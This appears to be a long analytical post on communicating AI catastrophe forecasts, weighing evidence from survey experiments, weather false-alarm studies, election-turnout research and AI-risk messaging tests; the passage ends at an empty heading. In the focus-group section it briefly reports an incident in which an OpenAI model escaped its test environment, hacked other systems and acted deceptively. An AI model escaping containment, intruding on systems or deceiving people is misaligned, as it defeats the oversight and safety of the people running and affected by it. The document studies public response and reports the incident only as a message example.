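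The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested whether giving people an early date makes them take AI more seriously. In March 2024, they ran a survey experiment with 2,440 US adults, randomly assigning people to read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group received no date. The study was published in the *Journal of Politics* and is described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025).

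Forecasts with earlier dates generally did not make people more worried about losing jobs to AI. They also did not increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Menon and Zhang found that the three groups that read a forecast, taken together, were more concerned about unemployment caused by technology than the control group but had the same policy preferences. Reading a forecast also barely changed when people expected jobs to disappear, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

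If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 610 people. An experiment with groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 standard deviations between two of them. The results are therefore strong evidence against a large effect of the date, but the experiment could have missed a small one.

When the forecasts were considered separately, only the 2060 one significantly raised worry about job loss. The researchers suggest that people may have found it more credible than a claim that AI would take their jobs within two years. The university's news release describes this result inconsistently, first reporting that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious and later that only the most distant date had a significant effect.

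Evidence from Sweden makes the credibility explanation plausible. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025) reports a survey in which most people did not expect AI ever to do all jobs as well as humans, and only 12% expected it within ten years. If Americans felt the same way in 2024, many would have dismissed a date of 2026. But an earlier American pilot survey, described in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, is evidence against this explanation. The median respondent gave a 44% chance that machines would reach a similarly high level by 2027, and 62% by 2037. People with those views should have found 2030 believable. The results may differ because the American survey asked for probabilities by fixed years, and people may give fairly high percentages to events they do not really expect.

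The 2060 result could also be a fluke, since one significant difference is not very surprising when a study tests three dates and several outcomes. It does not show that the 2060 forecast worried people more than the 2026 forecast did, because two groups can be almost the same even when only one differs significantly from the control group. Menon and Zhang did not test whether credibility was the reason. A simple test would be to ask people how likely they thought the forecast they had read was to come true.

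The experiment was about jobs, and people may respond differently to dates for superintelligence or extinction. Each participant also read a short text only once, two and a half years before the resignations and warnings of September 2026. Still, anyone who wants to publicise the earliest defensible date to alarm people into action should have some evidence that this works, and Menon and Zhang found very little effect when they looked for it.

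### What a missed date costs

A more predictable drawback of publicising an early date is that it will probably pass without the event. In the worked example, the chance of this is 79% for the mode, 50% for the median and 10% for the end of the 80% interval. These rates apply even if the forecaster's probabilities are perfectly accurate, in which case how often she seems to have raised a false alarm depends only on which summary she publicises.

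Weather researchers have studied whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings, a pattern called the cry wolf effect. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to decide, over a series of nights, whether to pay to salt a town's roads. Not salting saved money but brought a large penalty if the temperature fell below freezing. Participants saw a forecast of the overnight low and advice on whether to salt, and the researchers varied how often the advice was a false alarm.

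Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions. A slight reduction in the rate made no significant difference to whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of freezing to the forecast made people both more likely to follow the advice and better at deciding. *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error* (2012), an earlier set of road-salting experiments by the same pair, had a similar result. When forecasts became less accurate, people who saw only a temperature grew reluctant to act. This happened less to people who also saw how uncertain the forecast was, and they trusted the forecasts more.

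This suggests that a forecaster should publish a probability with any date, before the date passes. "A 31% chance by the end of 2030" prepares people for the likely case in which advanced AI has not arrived by then. An explanation given only in 2031 will sound like an excuse, even if it is accurate. It would also be a mistake to quote only a very late date to avoid false alarms. If a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of superintelligence by 2033, publicising only 2043 will rarely make her look foolish, but it will hide how soon she thinks superintelligence could come.

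The weather findings apply only partly to AI forecasts. People in the experiments made the same decision many times and soon saw the result, so they could learn how reliable the source's probabilities were. Someone who reads about AI may see only a few forecast dates pass in a decade, from different forecasters and for different milestones. They also have no cheap precaution, like salting the roads, that they can take each time.

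Superintelligence that has not arrived by 2030 may still be coming. At the end of 2026, the forecaster in the example gives it a 41% chance of arriving in the next five years. If it has not arrived by the end of 2030, and she has no other new evidence, her estimate for the *following* five years rises to 56%. People who stop worrying because her most likely year has passed would do so when she thinks arrival within five years is more likely than before.

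People would have only slight reason to trust a forecaster less after one missed date. Suppose she had put the chance of superintelligence by early 2030 at 21%, while a sceptic had put it at 1%. If it has not arrived by then, the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of 99/79, or about 1.25. A series of missed dates from the same forecaster would be much stronger evidence.

*AI 2027* will soon provide a real case of how people respond to a probabilistic forecast. According to the reader who quoted the August charts, Kokotajlo gives a 23% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2027, and so a 77% chance that it doesn't. But many people know only the title, and may think he was wrong if AGI hasn't arrived by then. Researchers could ask readers now what they think he predicted, show the 23% estimate to a randomly chosen half, and ask everyone in January 2028 how much they trust his next forecast.

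## Whether forecasts change what people do: the turnout evidence

Misreading a percentage or a date matters most when it changes what people do. Researchers have studied this mainly through voting, because officials record turnout and no comparable record exists for responses to AI. The worry that forecasts discourage voting became prominent after the 2016 US election. Messing's *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* quotes Hillary Clinton's account of people who apologised to her for not voting and explained, "I didn't think you needed me." Clinton suspected that published percentages, such as an 88% chance of winning, had made them complacent.

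### Why a forecast might keep a voter at home

The usual model of this decision comes from the economist Anthony Downs and the political scientists William Riker and Peter Ordeshook. A person votes if:

P × B + D > C

P is a voter's perceived chance that her vote decides the result, B is how much she benefits if her side wins, D is her sense of duty or the satisfaction she gets from voting, and C is the burden of voting, such as an hour in a queue. A forecast of a clear winner lowers P, but she still votes if D alone is bigger than C.

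Suppose a million people vote and the forecast error has a standard deviation of 2 points. In a toss-up, one extra vote has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing the winner. As the favourite's lead grows, that chance falls in proportion to e^(−z²/2), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the favourite's expected vote share exceeds 50%. If the favourite has an 84% chance of winning, z is 1 and a vote is 61% as likely to be decisive as in a toss-up. If the favourite has a 99% chance, it is 7% as likely.

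A voter who expects to gain $1,000 from her candidate's victory should therefore value her influence on a toss-up at one cent. A forecast should not matter to her, since it can only reduce that cent to a fraction of a cent. Gelman argues that this leaves out people who vote for the good of others. For them, B grows with the size of the population about as fast as P shrinks. If such a voter thinks the victory is worth $10 to each of two million residents, P × B is $200 in a toss-up, $121 when the favourite has an 84% chance, and $13 at 99%, so a forecast could easily change her decision.

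Gelman adds that a close race can also raise turnout without anyone thinking about the chance that their vote will decide it, because people talk about the race more and campaigns work harder to get their supporters out. This makes ordinary comparisons between close and lopsided elections hard to interpret.

### An election game with real money

Westwood and colleagues tested the effect of forecasts in a game with 1,171 people from an online panel. Each player started with $15 and played five rounds, each on a randomly chosen team. In each round, players said whether they intended to vote, saw a forecast supposedly based on everyone's answers, and then decided whether to pay $1 to vote for their team. They gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Since winning was worth $4 more than losing, voting made financial sense only for a player with more than a 1 in 4 chance of deciding the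 result.

The forecasts were random. Each gave a vote share between 40% and 60% and a chance of winning between 1% and 90%, with both numbers on the same side of 50%. Players voted less as the chance of winning moved away from even odds, whether their team was ahead or behind. A chance of winning 20 points away from 50% lowered voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a chance 40 points away lowered it by 6.9. The vote share had no detectable effect.

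Players don't seem to have calculated the probability that their vote would be decisive. In a follow-up, the researchers told people they were in groups of different sizes, from about 32 to about 512 members. A vote is far less likely to be decisive in the larger groups, but group size did not change how people reacted to the forecast. People who did well on a test of reasoning about probabilities also reacted much like everyone else. Westwood and colleagues conclude that people have only a rough sense of whether their vote might matter, and that a high or low win probability weakens that sense.

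The experiment is weak evidence that vote shares don't affect turnout. Voting fell by 0.17 points for each point the win probability moved from 50%, and by nearly as much, 0.13 points, for each point the vote share moved from 50%. But the vote share never moved more than 10 points from even, so a slope of 0.17 would have produced a drop of at most 1.7 points, too small for this experiment to detect reliably. The players also saw both numbers on the same screen, and people who ignore a vote share shown next to a win probability might still pay attention to one shown alone.

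In real forecasts, however, win probabilities cover a much wider range than vote shares. Gelman gives the example of a 52% vote share and an 84% chance of winning. With a slope of 0.17 turnout points per point away from 50%, the vote share would lower turnout by about 0.3 points and the win probability by nearly 6. So a win probability could discourage more voters just because it is further from 50%.

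### People who expected an easy win

Westwood and colleagues also looked at the American National Election Studies, which have surveyed people's expectations before presidential elections since 1952. People who said one candidate would "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote than people who expected a close race. The comparison adjusted for past voting, party, election year and the actual margin.

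This is only a correlation. People who follow politics less closely may be both more likely to expect an easy win and less likely to vote, and past voting doesn't fully measure interest in the current election. Someone who has already decided not to vote may also tell an interviewer that the result is obvious. Messing describes the outcome as *reported* voting, which depends on honest answers. Most of these elections took place before forecasters routinely published win probabilities, so the surveys provide little evidence about the effect of presenting forecasts as probabilities.

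Even if the whole difference were causal, it would be small. If forecasts had convinced an extra tenth of Clinton's supporters in 2016 that she would win easily, and this group had cast 2.5% fewer votes as a result, she would have lost 0.25% of her votes, or about 0.12% of all votes cast. She lost Michigan by 0.2%, Pennsylvania by 0.7% and Wisconsin by 0.8%. The effect in the game was large enough to change those results, but only if her supporters reacted as the players did and Donald Trump's supporters did not.

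Evidence that the two sides reacted differently is weak. Researchers found no difference in the game between players on leading and trailing teams. *It's the Forecasts, not the Polls* reports a later reanalysis in which Democrats and independents voted less after seeing probabilistic forecasts and Republicans did not. That fits the story about 2016, but researchers who divide a sample into groups after the fact can find such patterns by chance.

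### What happens in real elections

French voters in the Caribbean and French Polynesia used to vote knowing who had won. Mainland France has about 96% of the country's population, and its very accurate exit polls came out while these western territories were still voting, by nine in the morning in French Polynesia. A reform that took effect in 2005 moved voting in the western territories to the day before the mainland's.

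*Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) compares these territories with French territories further east, which had always voted before the results came out. Between the presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, average turnout rose from 46% to 65% in the west and from 55% to 64% in the east. The paper estimates that knowing the result had lowered turnout by about 11 points, though estimates from a longer run of elections range from about 6 to 14. The reform also moved voting from Sunday to Saturday, but that probably doesn't explain the change. The paper found no significant effect on turnout in parliamentary elections, where the mainland results don't decide who wins the local seat.

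This is strong evidence that people vote less when they already know the result, but an exit poll that is almost always right is much more conclusive than an 84% forecast. Even so, 46% of people in the western territories voted in 2002. Most of them had almost no chance of changing the result, so duty, habit or the wish to express an opinion must have been enough to make them vote.

Other exit polls had smaller effects. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* estimates that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after Belgian and Swiss media published early results of the presidential run-off. But before-and-after comparisons can mislead. *Exit polls and voter turnout*, a theoretical study prompted by a Danish referendum in 2009, shows that an exit poll can affect voting before it comes out. For example, people who know one is coming may wait to see whether their vote is needed.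 The total effect on turnout could be positive or negative.

In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) studied 52 Swiss referendums using daily counts of postal ballots in Geneva. When a national poll before the vote was one standard deviation closer than usual, turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days and was still higher on the final day. Close polls were also followed by more political advertising, but only after three days, too late to explain the initial rise.

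These were ordinary polls that reported shares of support without win probabilities, so people do respond to vote shares, even though Westwood's players did not. The effect was strongest in places that favoured the side behind in the poll, which suggests that being narrowly behind motivates people. Morton and colleagues found that people who knew the result were more likely to vote for the winner. Perhaps people support a losing side while it can still win, but favour the winner once it can't.

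An advantage of field experiments is that researchers decide who gets which information. *One in a Million* (Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which voters in the 2010 elections for US state governors estimated, before and after seeing a poll, how close their race would be. Some saw a poll that made the race look close and others saw one that didn't. Their beliefs moved in the expected direction, but turnout did not change. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between poll information and turnout.

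Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of this evidence depends on how much the polls changed people's beliefs. Bursztyn and colleagues think the changes may not have lasted. Voters see plenty of other news about a race, so by election day the two groups may have had similar beliefs about how close it was. If so, comparing their turnout would show little about whether those beliefs affect voting.

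*Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout* (Biggers, Hendry and Huber, 2024) did find an effect. In seven states, callers told some people that a few votes had decided a certain type of contest, and told others that many votes had. People who heard about smaller margins were more likely to vote, and that message raised turnout more than a standard reminder to vote. A phone call may have made the possibility of a decisive vote feel more real than a poll did. The callers also described contests in general, so later news about one race was less likely to contradict them.

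### How much of the worry survives

On a FiveThirtyEight podcast in February 2018, Silver defended win probabilities as the better guide to a race, according to Good Authority. Messing, who co-wrote the study, replies that it was about confusion, not accuracy, and that people can be confused and still end up closer to the truth.

A voter who correctly understands that her candidate has an 87% chance of winning may decide that voting isn't worth an hour in a queue. Her absence could matter, but the forecast informed her accurately. If she stayed at home because she mistook the 87% chance for a predicted landslide, the forecast would have distorted her decision. The game recorded whether people voted but could not separate these reasons, so it doesn't settle whether forecasts distort turnout.

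Urminsky found no significant effect on people's stated intention to vote when he combined four studies with 854 participants. Gelman rightly objects that this result can't rule out an effect large enough to matter in a close election. Urminsky argues more convincingly that a forecast's format affects beliefs most in lopsided races, where a very large number of people would have to stay home to change the winner.

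The evidence still supports the claim that people vote less when they think a contest is already decided. The effect is large when the result is known and probably small under the ordinary uncertainty of a campaign. The narrower claim, that publishing a win probability instead of a vote share lowers turnout in real elections, is based mostly on a game in which no participant saw a vote share alone. Messing acknowledges in Good Authority that he knows of no research showing that forecasts kept enough Democrats at home to affect the 2016 result.

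### The same model for AI risk

Someone deciding whether to act on a warning about AI, perhaps by writing to a politician or joining a campaign, also weighs benefits against costs. P is the chance that an action makes a difference, so it corresponds here to perceived efficacy, a person's belief that their own or collective action can change the outcome. The probability of catastrophe belongs in B, not P, because preventing a likely disaster is worth more than preventing an unlikely one.

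The model can be written as:

*e* × (*r* × *L*) + D > C

Here *r* is the risk if she does nothing, *L* is how much she values avoiding the catastrophe, and *e* is the fraction of the risk she thinks her action would remove. The product *r* × *L* replaces B, and *e* replaces P.

Take a woman who is thinking about spending an evening on a campaign for AI safety rules. The evening costs her £40 in time and effort, and she gets £15 worth of satisfaction from doing her part. She would value avoiding the catastrophe at £1 billion, mostly for other people's sake, and thinks her evening would remove one part in a million of the risk. She starts out believing that the risk is 1%, then reads an expert's estimate of 10% and accepts it. All these figures are invented, but they show how the same estimate can push her either way:

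| What she believes | Risk (*r*) | Fraction removed (*e*) | *e* × *r* × *L* | Total with duty | Does she go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reading the estimate | 1% | 1 in 1 million | £10 | £25 | No |
| Risk is higher, action works as well as before | 10% | 1 in 1 million | £100 | £115 | Yes |
| Risk is higher, and almost nothing can stop it | 10% | 1 in 50 million | £2 | £17 | No |

If her belief in the campaign stays the same, the higher estimate makes the evening worth ten times as much to her, and she goes. If she concludes from it that disaster is practically inevitable, her belief in the campaign falls by a factor of 50, and the evening is worth less to her than when she thought the risk was 1%. In general, a higher estimate discourages action if it lowers people's belief that acting will help by a larger factor than it raises the risk they perceive.

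An estimate of 10% doesn't by itself justify fatalism, since it leaves a 90% chance that the catastrophe doesn't happen. But it's also consistent with the possibility that people can do little to reduce the risk. One expert might give 10% because companies are skipping precautions that governments could require, and another because the technical problem may have no solution. The first view is a good reason to campaign for rules, and a much stronger one than the second. A reader who sees only the percentage has to guess which view the expert holds.

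Perceived efficacy can also fall because people feel safe. Clinton supporters who stayed home thought she would win without them, and someone who reads that senators are already discussing AI may decide there's no need to write a letter. Surveys should therefore ask people who report low efficacy why they think their actions won't matter. Telling complacent people that the problem is solvable could make them even less likely to act.

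The turnout results carry over to AI only in this general way. In the game, people voted most when the chances were near 50:50, but that doesn't mean a 50% p(doom) would motivate people more than a 10% one. A 10% chance of winning suggests the contest is nearly decided, but a 10% risk may be easy to reduce, just as wearing a seat belt greatly reduces a driver's already small chance of dying in a crash. The French voters are perhaps more relevant, because many of them voted when it could no longer affect the result. A sense of duty may keep some people campaigning on AI even if they doubt their efforts will work. Experiments on AI messages would have to measure efficacy and action directly to find out how common each reaction is.

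### Warnings that make themselves false

A forecast can change the event it predicts. If enough of the favourite's supporters stay at home because of an 88% forecast, her real chance falls below 88%. Forecasts may also have affected officials' decisions in 2016. Westwood and colleagues cite James Comey, then director of the FBI, who said he told Congress about the reopened investigation into Clinton's emails because he was certain she would win. Polls or general opinion could have made him just as certain, so this isn't proof that forecasts were responsible.

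For AI, prompting people to act is often the purpose of the warning. Imagine a 20% risk of catastrophe over the next decade if nobody publishes an estimate, and suppose that each percentage point in a published estimate prompts enough action to cut the risk by half a point. A forecaster who publishes 20% brings the risk down to 10%, which makes her estimate twice as high as the real risk. If she had published 10%, people would have done less and the risk would have been 15%. The only estimate *q* that is still accurate after people respond to it satisfies:

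*q* = 20 − 0.5*q*, which gives *q* ≈ 13.3

But publishing 13.3% leaves the risk higher than publishing 20% would, so a forecaster who cares more about preventing the catastrophe than about being accurate has a reason to exaggerate. Politicians face the same temptation. *Calling gevald* (Yechiam and Zeif, 2024) describes politicians who used pessimistic forecasts to get their own supporters to vote ("gevald" is a Yiddish cry of alarm). This works only while people believe the forecasts, and people who discover that a forecaster inflates her numbers have good reason to discount her next forecast.

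Conditional estimates mostly avoid this problem. An estimate of "20% if governments and companies do nothing new" can be accurate whether or not people respond to it, because their response changes whether the condition holds, not the forecaster's belief about what would happen if it did. But Hubinger would have to lower his unconditional figure if people reacted to warnings more strongly than he expected, even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

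A forecaster can also use two conditional estimates to show how much she thinks action would help. If she puts the risk at 20% without a particular set of safety rules and 8% with them, readers learn that she thinks the rules would remove three-fifths of the risk. With a single estimate, they would have to guess whether she thinks anything can be done. They still have to judge how likely a campaign is to get the rules adopted and how much one more supporter would help.

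However, nobody can check the 20% estimate if governments act. When no catastrophe follows, the forecaster can say that the warning worked, and a sceptic can say that there was never much danger. The forecaster can make this argument a little easier to settle by listing in advance which rules and precautions would lower her estimate, and by how much. If she later claimed that her warning had prevented a catastrophe, people could at least check whether anyone had adopted those measures.

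## Experiments on AI risk messages

People rarely see an estimate of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, on its own. It usually comes with a story about machines escaping control, an argument, or news of a resignation. Researchers have tested messages like these on the public, but almost always by changing the story or the argument. No published experiment seems to have given different groups different probabilities of an AI catastrophe, or the same probability in different formats. The experiments therefore provide a fair amount of evidence about how people respond to AI risk messages, but little about how they respond to probability estimates.

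### Do extinction stories distract from present harms?

Critics often argue that warnings about extinction from AI draw attention away from harm AI already does, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments on 10,800 people in the US and Britain between February and June 2024. A control group saw no headlines, while each of the other groups read five headlines with their opening lines, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would read about different topics in the same style.

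The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not reliably reduce concern about present harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference fell just short of significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not replicate this result, and judging by its published p-values, a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely.

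This is good evidence against the simplest version of the critics' claim. But people rated each risk on its own scale, so they could worry about all of them at once. Newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time, so the critics may still be right about editors and politicians. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks and whether they would sign a petition, which would come closer to measuring priorities and action, but their main text doesn't report results for either question.

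The clearest effect was on a question that mixed several things together: how likely it was that AI would "cause or be capable of causing" each problem. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this and added separate questions about likelihood and impact. Their main text reports no effect of the headlines on the perceived likelihood of a catastrophe, so the headlines may have made readers more convinced that AI could kill everyone without making them more convinced that it will.

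### Changed answers and changed minds

AI Impacts, the group behind the best-known expert survey, asked the American public for probabilities in what it calls a "small and scrappy poll", reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. In the main round, about 500 people estimated the probability that, if humanity develops very advanced AI, it will cause extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered". Each person then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave the probability again. The estimates averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

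After reading an argument, 65% of people gave the same estimate as before, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by only about 1.3 points. If people who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a gap this large between the two groups would still occur about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that advanced AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. People ranked it third most compelling of the eleven, but the ratings were close, with every argument averaging between 2 and 3 out of 5. It came third from last at raising risk estimates, ahead of two real arguments.

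A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* plausibly suggested that people may have rated the dummy as a good argument *about music*. If so, their ratings were reasonable, but "compelling" is a poor measure for the other ten arguments too, because someone might give 4 out of 5 to a well-written case for AI risk without believing its conclusion.

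Changes in probability are also an imperfect measure. A person who answers 26% and then 24% may have changed her mind slightly, or may have failed to hit the same spot on a slider. People who used a slider changed their answers more often, in both directions, than people who typed a number or pressed a button. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Averaging over many people cancels random slips like these, but not a systematic bias such as a wish to give the answer the researcher seems to want.

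The dummy argument could in principle solve this problem. Its readers also answered twice and believed they were reading about a threat to humanity, but any average change in their estimates can't be a response to evidence about extinction. Subtracting that change from the change for a real argument would leave something closer to a true update. But with 500 people split among eleven arguments, each argument had only about 45 readers. If 20% of a group that size raise their estimates, the standard error is 6 percentage points, so most of the ranking of the arguments could be due to chance.

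The context in which an argument appears may matter as much as the argument itself. AI Impacts' first round listed counterarguments under every argument, and of 40 answers, 21 went down and 7 went up. Without the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. This comparison is between small, separate rounds, not randomly assigned groups, but a journalist who ends a story about extinction with a sceptic's reply may leave readers less worried than they were at the start.

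The argument from expert opinion, which said that experts gave human extinction substantial credence, "e.g. 5%", was the least effective at raising estimates. Commenters pointed out that most participants had started above 5%, so deferring to the experts would have lowered their estimates. Of the results here, this is the closest to a test of a published probability. If the commenters are right, whether publishing a number makes people more afraid depends on their starting estimate, and the same 5% would reassure this audience but alarm one that started at 1%.

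People may instead have taken the 5% as a hint about what a normal answer looks like, as the graduates who answered in odds may have done with their list of examples. AI Impacts tested only one version of the expert argument, so we can't tell whether people were deferring to the experts or following a hint. Giving some readers 5%, some 30% and some no figure would at least show whether the number affected their answers.

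Researchers can find much larger effects by asking people whether their views have changed. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks from AI. Wilson's article may have been more persuasive than AI Impacts' arguments, but the question invites people to report a change, and someone who has just read an alarming article may find it odd to say it had no effect.

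### A talk to people who came to hear it

A survey at Harvard in March 2026 found larger changes in stated probabilities. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares report the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

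The median estimate of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50% before the event and 70% after it. Those figures are the midpoints of two answer ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. The mean, also calculated from midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. Because the median could only change by moving to another range, a few people switching from the lower range to the higher one were enough to raise it by 20 points. "The average estimate rose by six points" would be a fairer headline than "from 50% to 70%".

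After the talk, 29 people gave a higher answer than before and only 6 gave a lower one, which is very unlikely to be chance. The cause is harder to establish. There was no control group, so we don't know how the same people would have answered a second time without the talk. Some may have given a higher answer because they felt it was expected after an hour in a room with a persuasive speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. If the organisers had let a random half of the applicants attend and surveyed both halves afterwards, the difference between the halves would have measured the effect of the event. That effect would still have included social pressure, which a second survey some weeks later might have reduced.

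The sample was also self-selected, which a control group drawn from the same applicants would not fix. About 180 people attended Soares's weekday evening talk about the book, and 89 of them completed both surveys. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The 70% median applies only to this audience and is conditional on largely unimpeded AI development.

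The most interesting result is how the changes varied with what people said they already knew. One person who had heard nothing at all about the subject is missing from this table:

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
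| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Newcomers probably moved most because the arguments were new to them. The expert row is weak evidence because it covers only ten self-described experts, two of whom moved down. People rated their prior familiarity after the event, when an hour of discussion might have changed what they counted as knowing a great deal. Newcomers also became more confident in their estimates, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole group. That is a large increase for one evening, given that specialists still disagree on the question.

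In a randomised study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about a tenth of those he had emailed. Each read one of four passages. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a WIRED article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly.

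Field takes this as a sign that experts hold settled worldviews. That may be right, but only 87 people reached the final questions, about 22 per passage, and a moderate effect could go undetected in groups that small. Prior familiarity with the arguments alone doesn't explain the result either, since 63 percent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival.

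### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

The model in the previous section implies that a frightening message can fail if it makes people feel that nothing will help. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes a randomised study that measured something close to this. For a master's dissertation at Oxford, Johanna Roniger had 1,200 Americans read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or, in the control group, no article. One article covered only the dangers, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope. Roniger varied the tone but did not test different probabilities.

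The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Among its readers, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest rating of 7, compared with 2% of the control group. The share who chose the lowest rating was a third of the control group's. The article also increased support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other two did.

All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest after the hopeful article, but the differences between the articles were not significant. An automated summary posted under Roniger's account nevertheless states that a hopeful appeal "creates greater support for AI regulation". In her own, more careful reading, people who felt afraid were more likely to support regulation, and the hopeful article seems to have raised support about as much as the others by making regulation look more effective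 and by being more believable.

This fits the idea that people need to see both a danger and a way to reduce it. But it is weaker evidence than the comparison between articles, because Roniger did not randomly assign people's beliefs about whether regulation works. Those who already liked regulation may have been more willing to call it effective. Each tone also had only one article, so some other difference in the writing could explain the results. Roniger says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses and finds it hard to draw solid recommendations from the study. Partial funding from Lightspeed Grants made the large sample possible.

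The frightening and hopeful articles also made people slightly more likely to say they would read or talk about AI risks in the next six months. Roniger did not check whether they later did so.

### What "mobilise" measured

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the strongest claim about action, namely that existential risk is the worst theme for mobilising the public and that jobs and children are the best. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, with three messages on each of six themes (the other three were inequality, mental health and weapons of mass destruction). In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages picked at random and chose the best and the worst at spurring action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

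"Mobilise" therefore means that people picked a message as more likely than three others to make them act. Nobody signed a petition or contacted anyone. Forced choices are a good way to rank messages, because people can't call all of them excellent, but the ranking doesn't show whether any message would make people act. People have to choose a best and a worst message even if all four would move them to act or none would, so existential risk could have come last in either case. Including a control group that read no message and offering everyone a real petition at the end would have distinguished these cases.

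The focus groups behind the paper give a further reason to doubt its ranking of jobs as the top theme for political mobilisation. Participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected their own employment with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

The abstract also overstates the results. It calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but the theme came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second from last in some other groups. Each theme had three messages, so one unpopular message can lower a theme's average a lot. A single message about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two together scored about zero, meaning that people picked them as best and worst about equally often.

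Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations, and they want a public movement for AI regulation. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, so they are not trying to play down extinction, but they do have a stake in a particular messaging strategy. Before describing the test, they argue for several pages that extinction messages are bound to struggle because people avoid thinking about death and can't relate an AI takeover to their own lives. They then present the test as validation, though they concede that they have no direct evidence that these psychological mechanisms apply to AI.

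The ranking could still be right. Hoes and Gilardi, who were not planning a campaign, also found that people thought present harms more likely than existential ones. But a fairer comparison would have the extinction messages written by people who believe in them.

### Who gives the warning

People inside AI companies issued the warnings of September 2026, a few weeks after the message-testing firm Engagious found that some Americans distrust such sources. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and mid-August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial as they follow a script, so researchers can see which lines they like.

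The first script cited warnings by Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced them with the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and concludes that a real example made catastrophe plausible to people who had dismissed it as fearmongering.

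That is believable, but the design can't establish it, because Engagious made other changes between the rounds that could also have helped. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI dehumanises them, and added a line admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The published summary gives no dial scores, number of participants or sponsor. It calls the optimistic comparison script the "opposition", which suggests that the work was for a campaign in favour of AI rules. Such a client would welcome the conclusion that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails".

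In the first round, participants supported six specific policies, including government testing of AI systems and a compulsory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked "more regulation" as an idea but were more open to particular rules. If these results hold in a proper sample, campaigners might win support for safety rules without convincing anyone that p(doom) is 10%.

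### From belief to action

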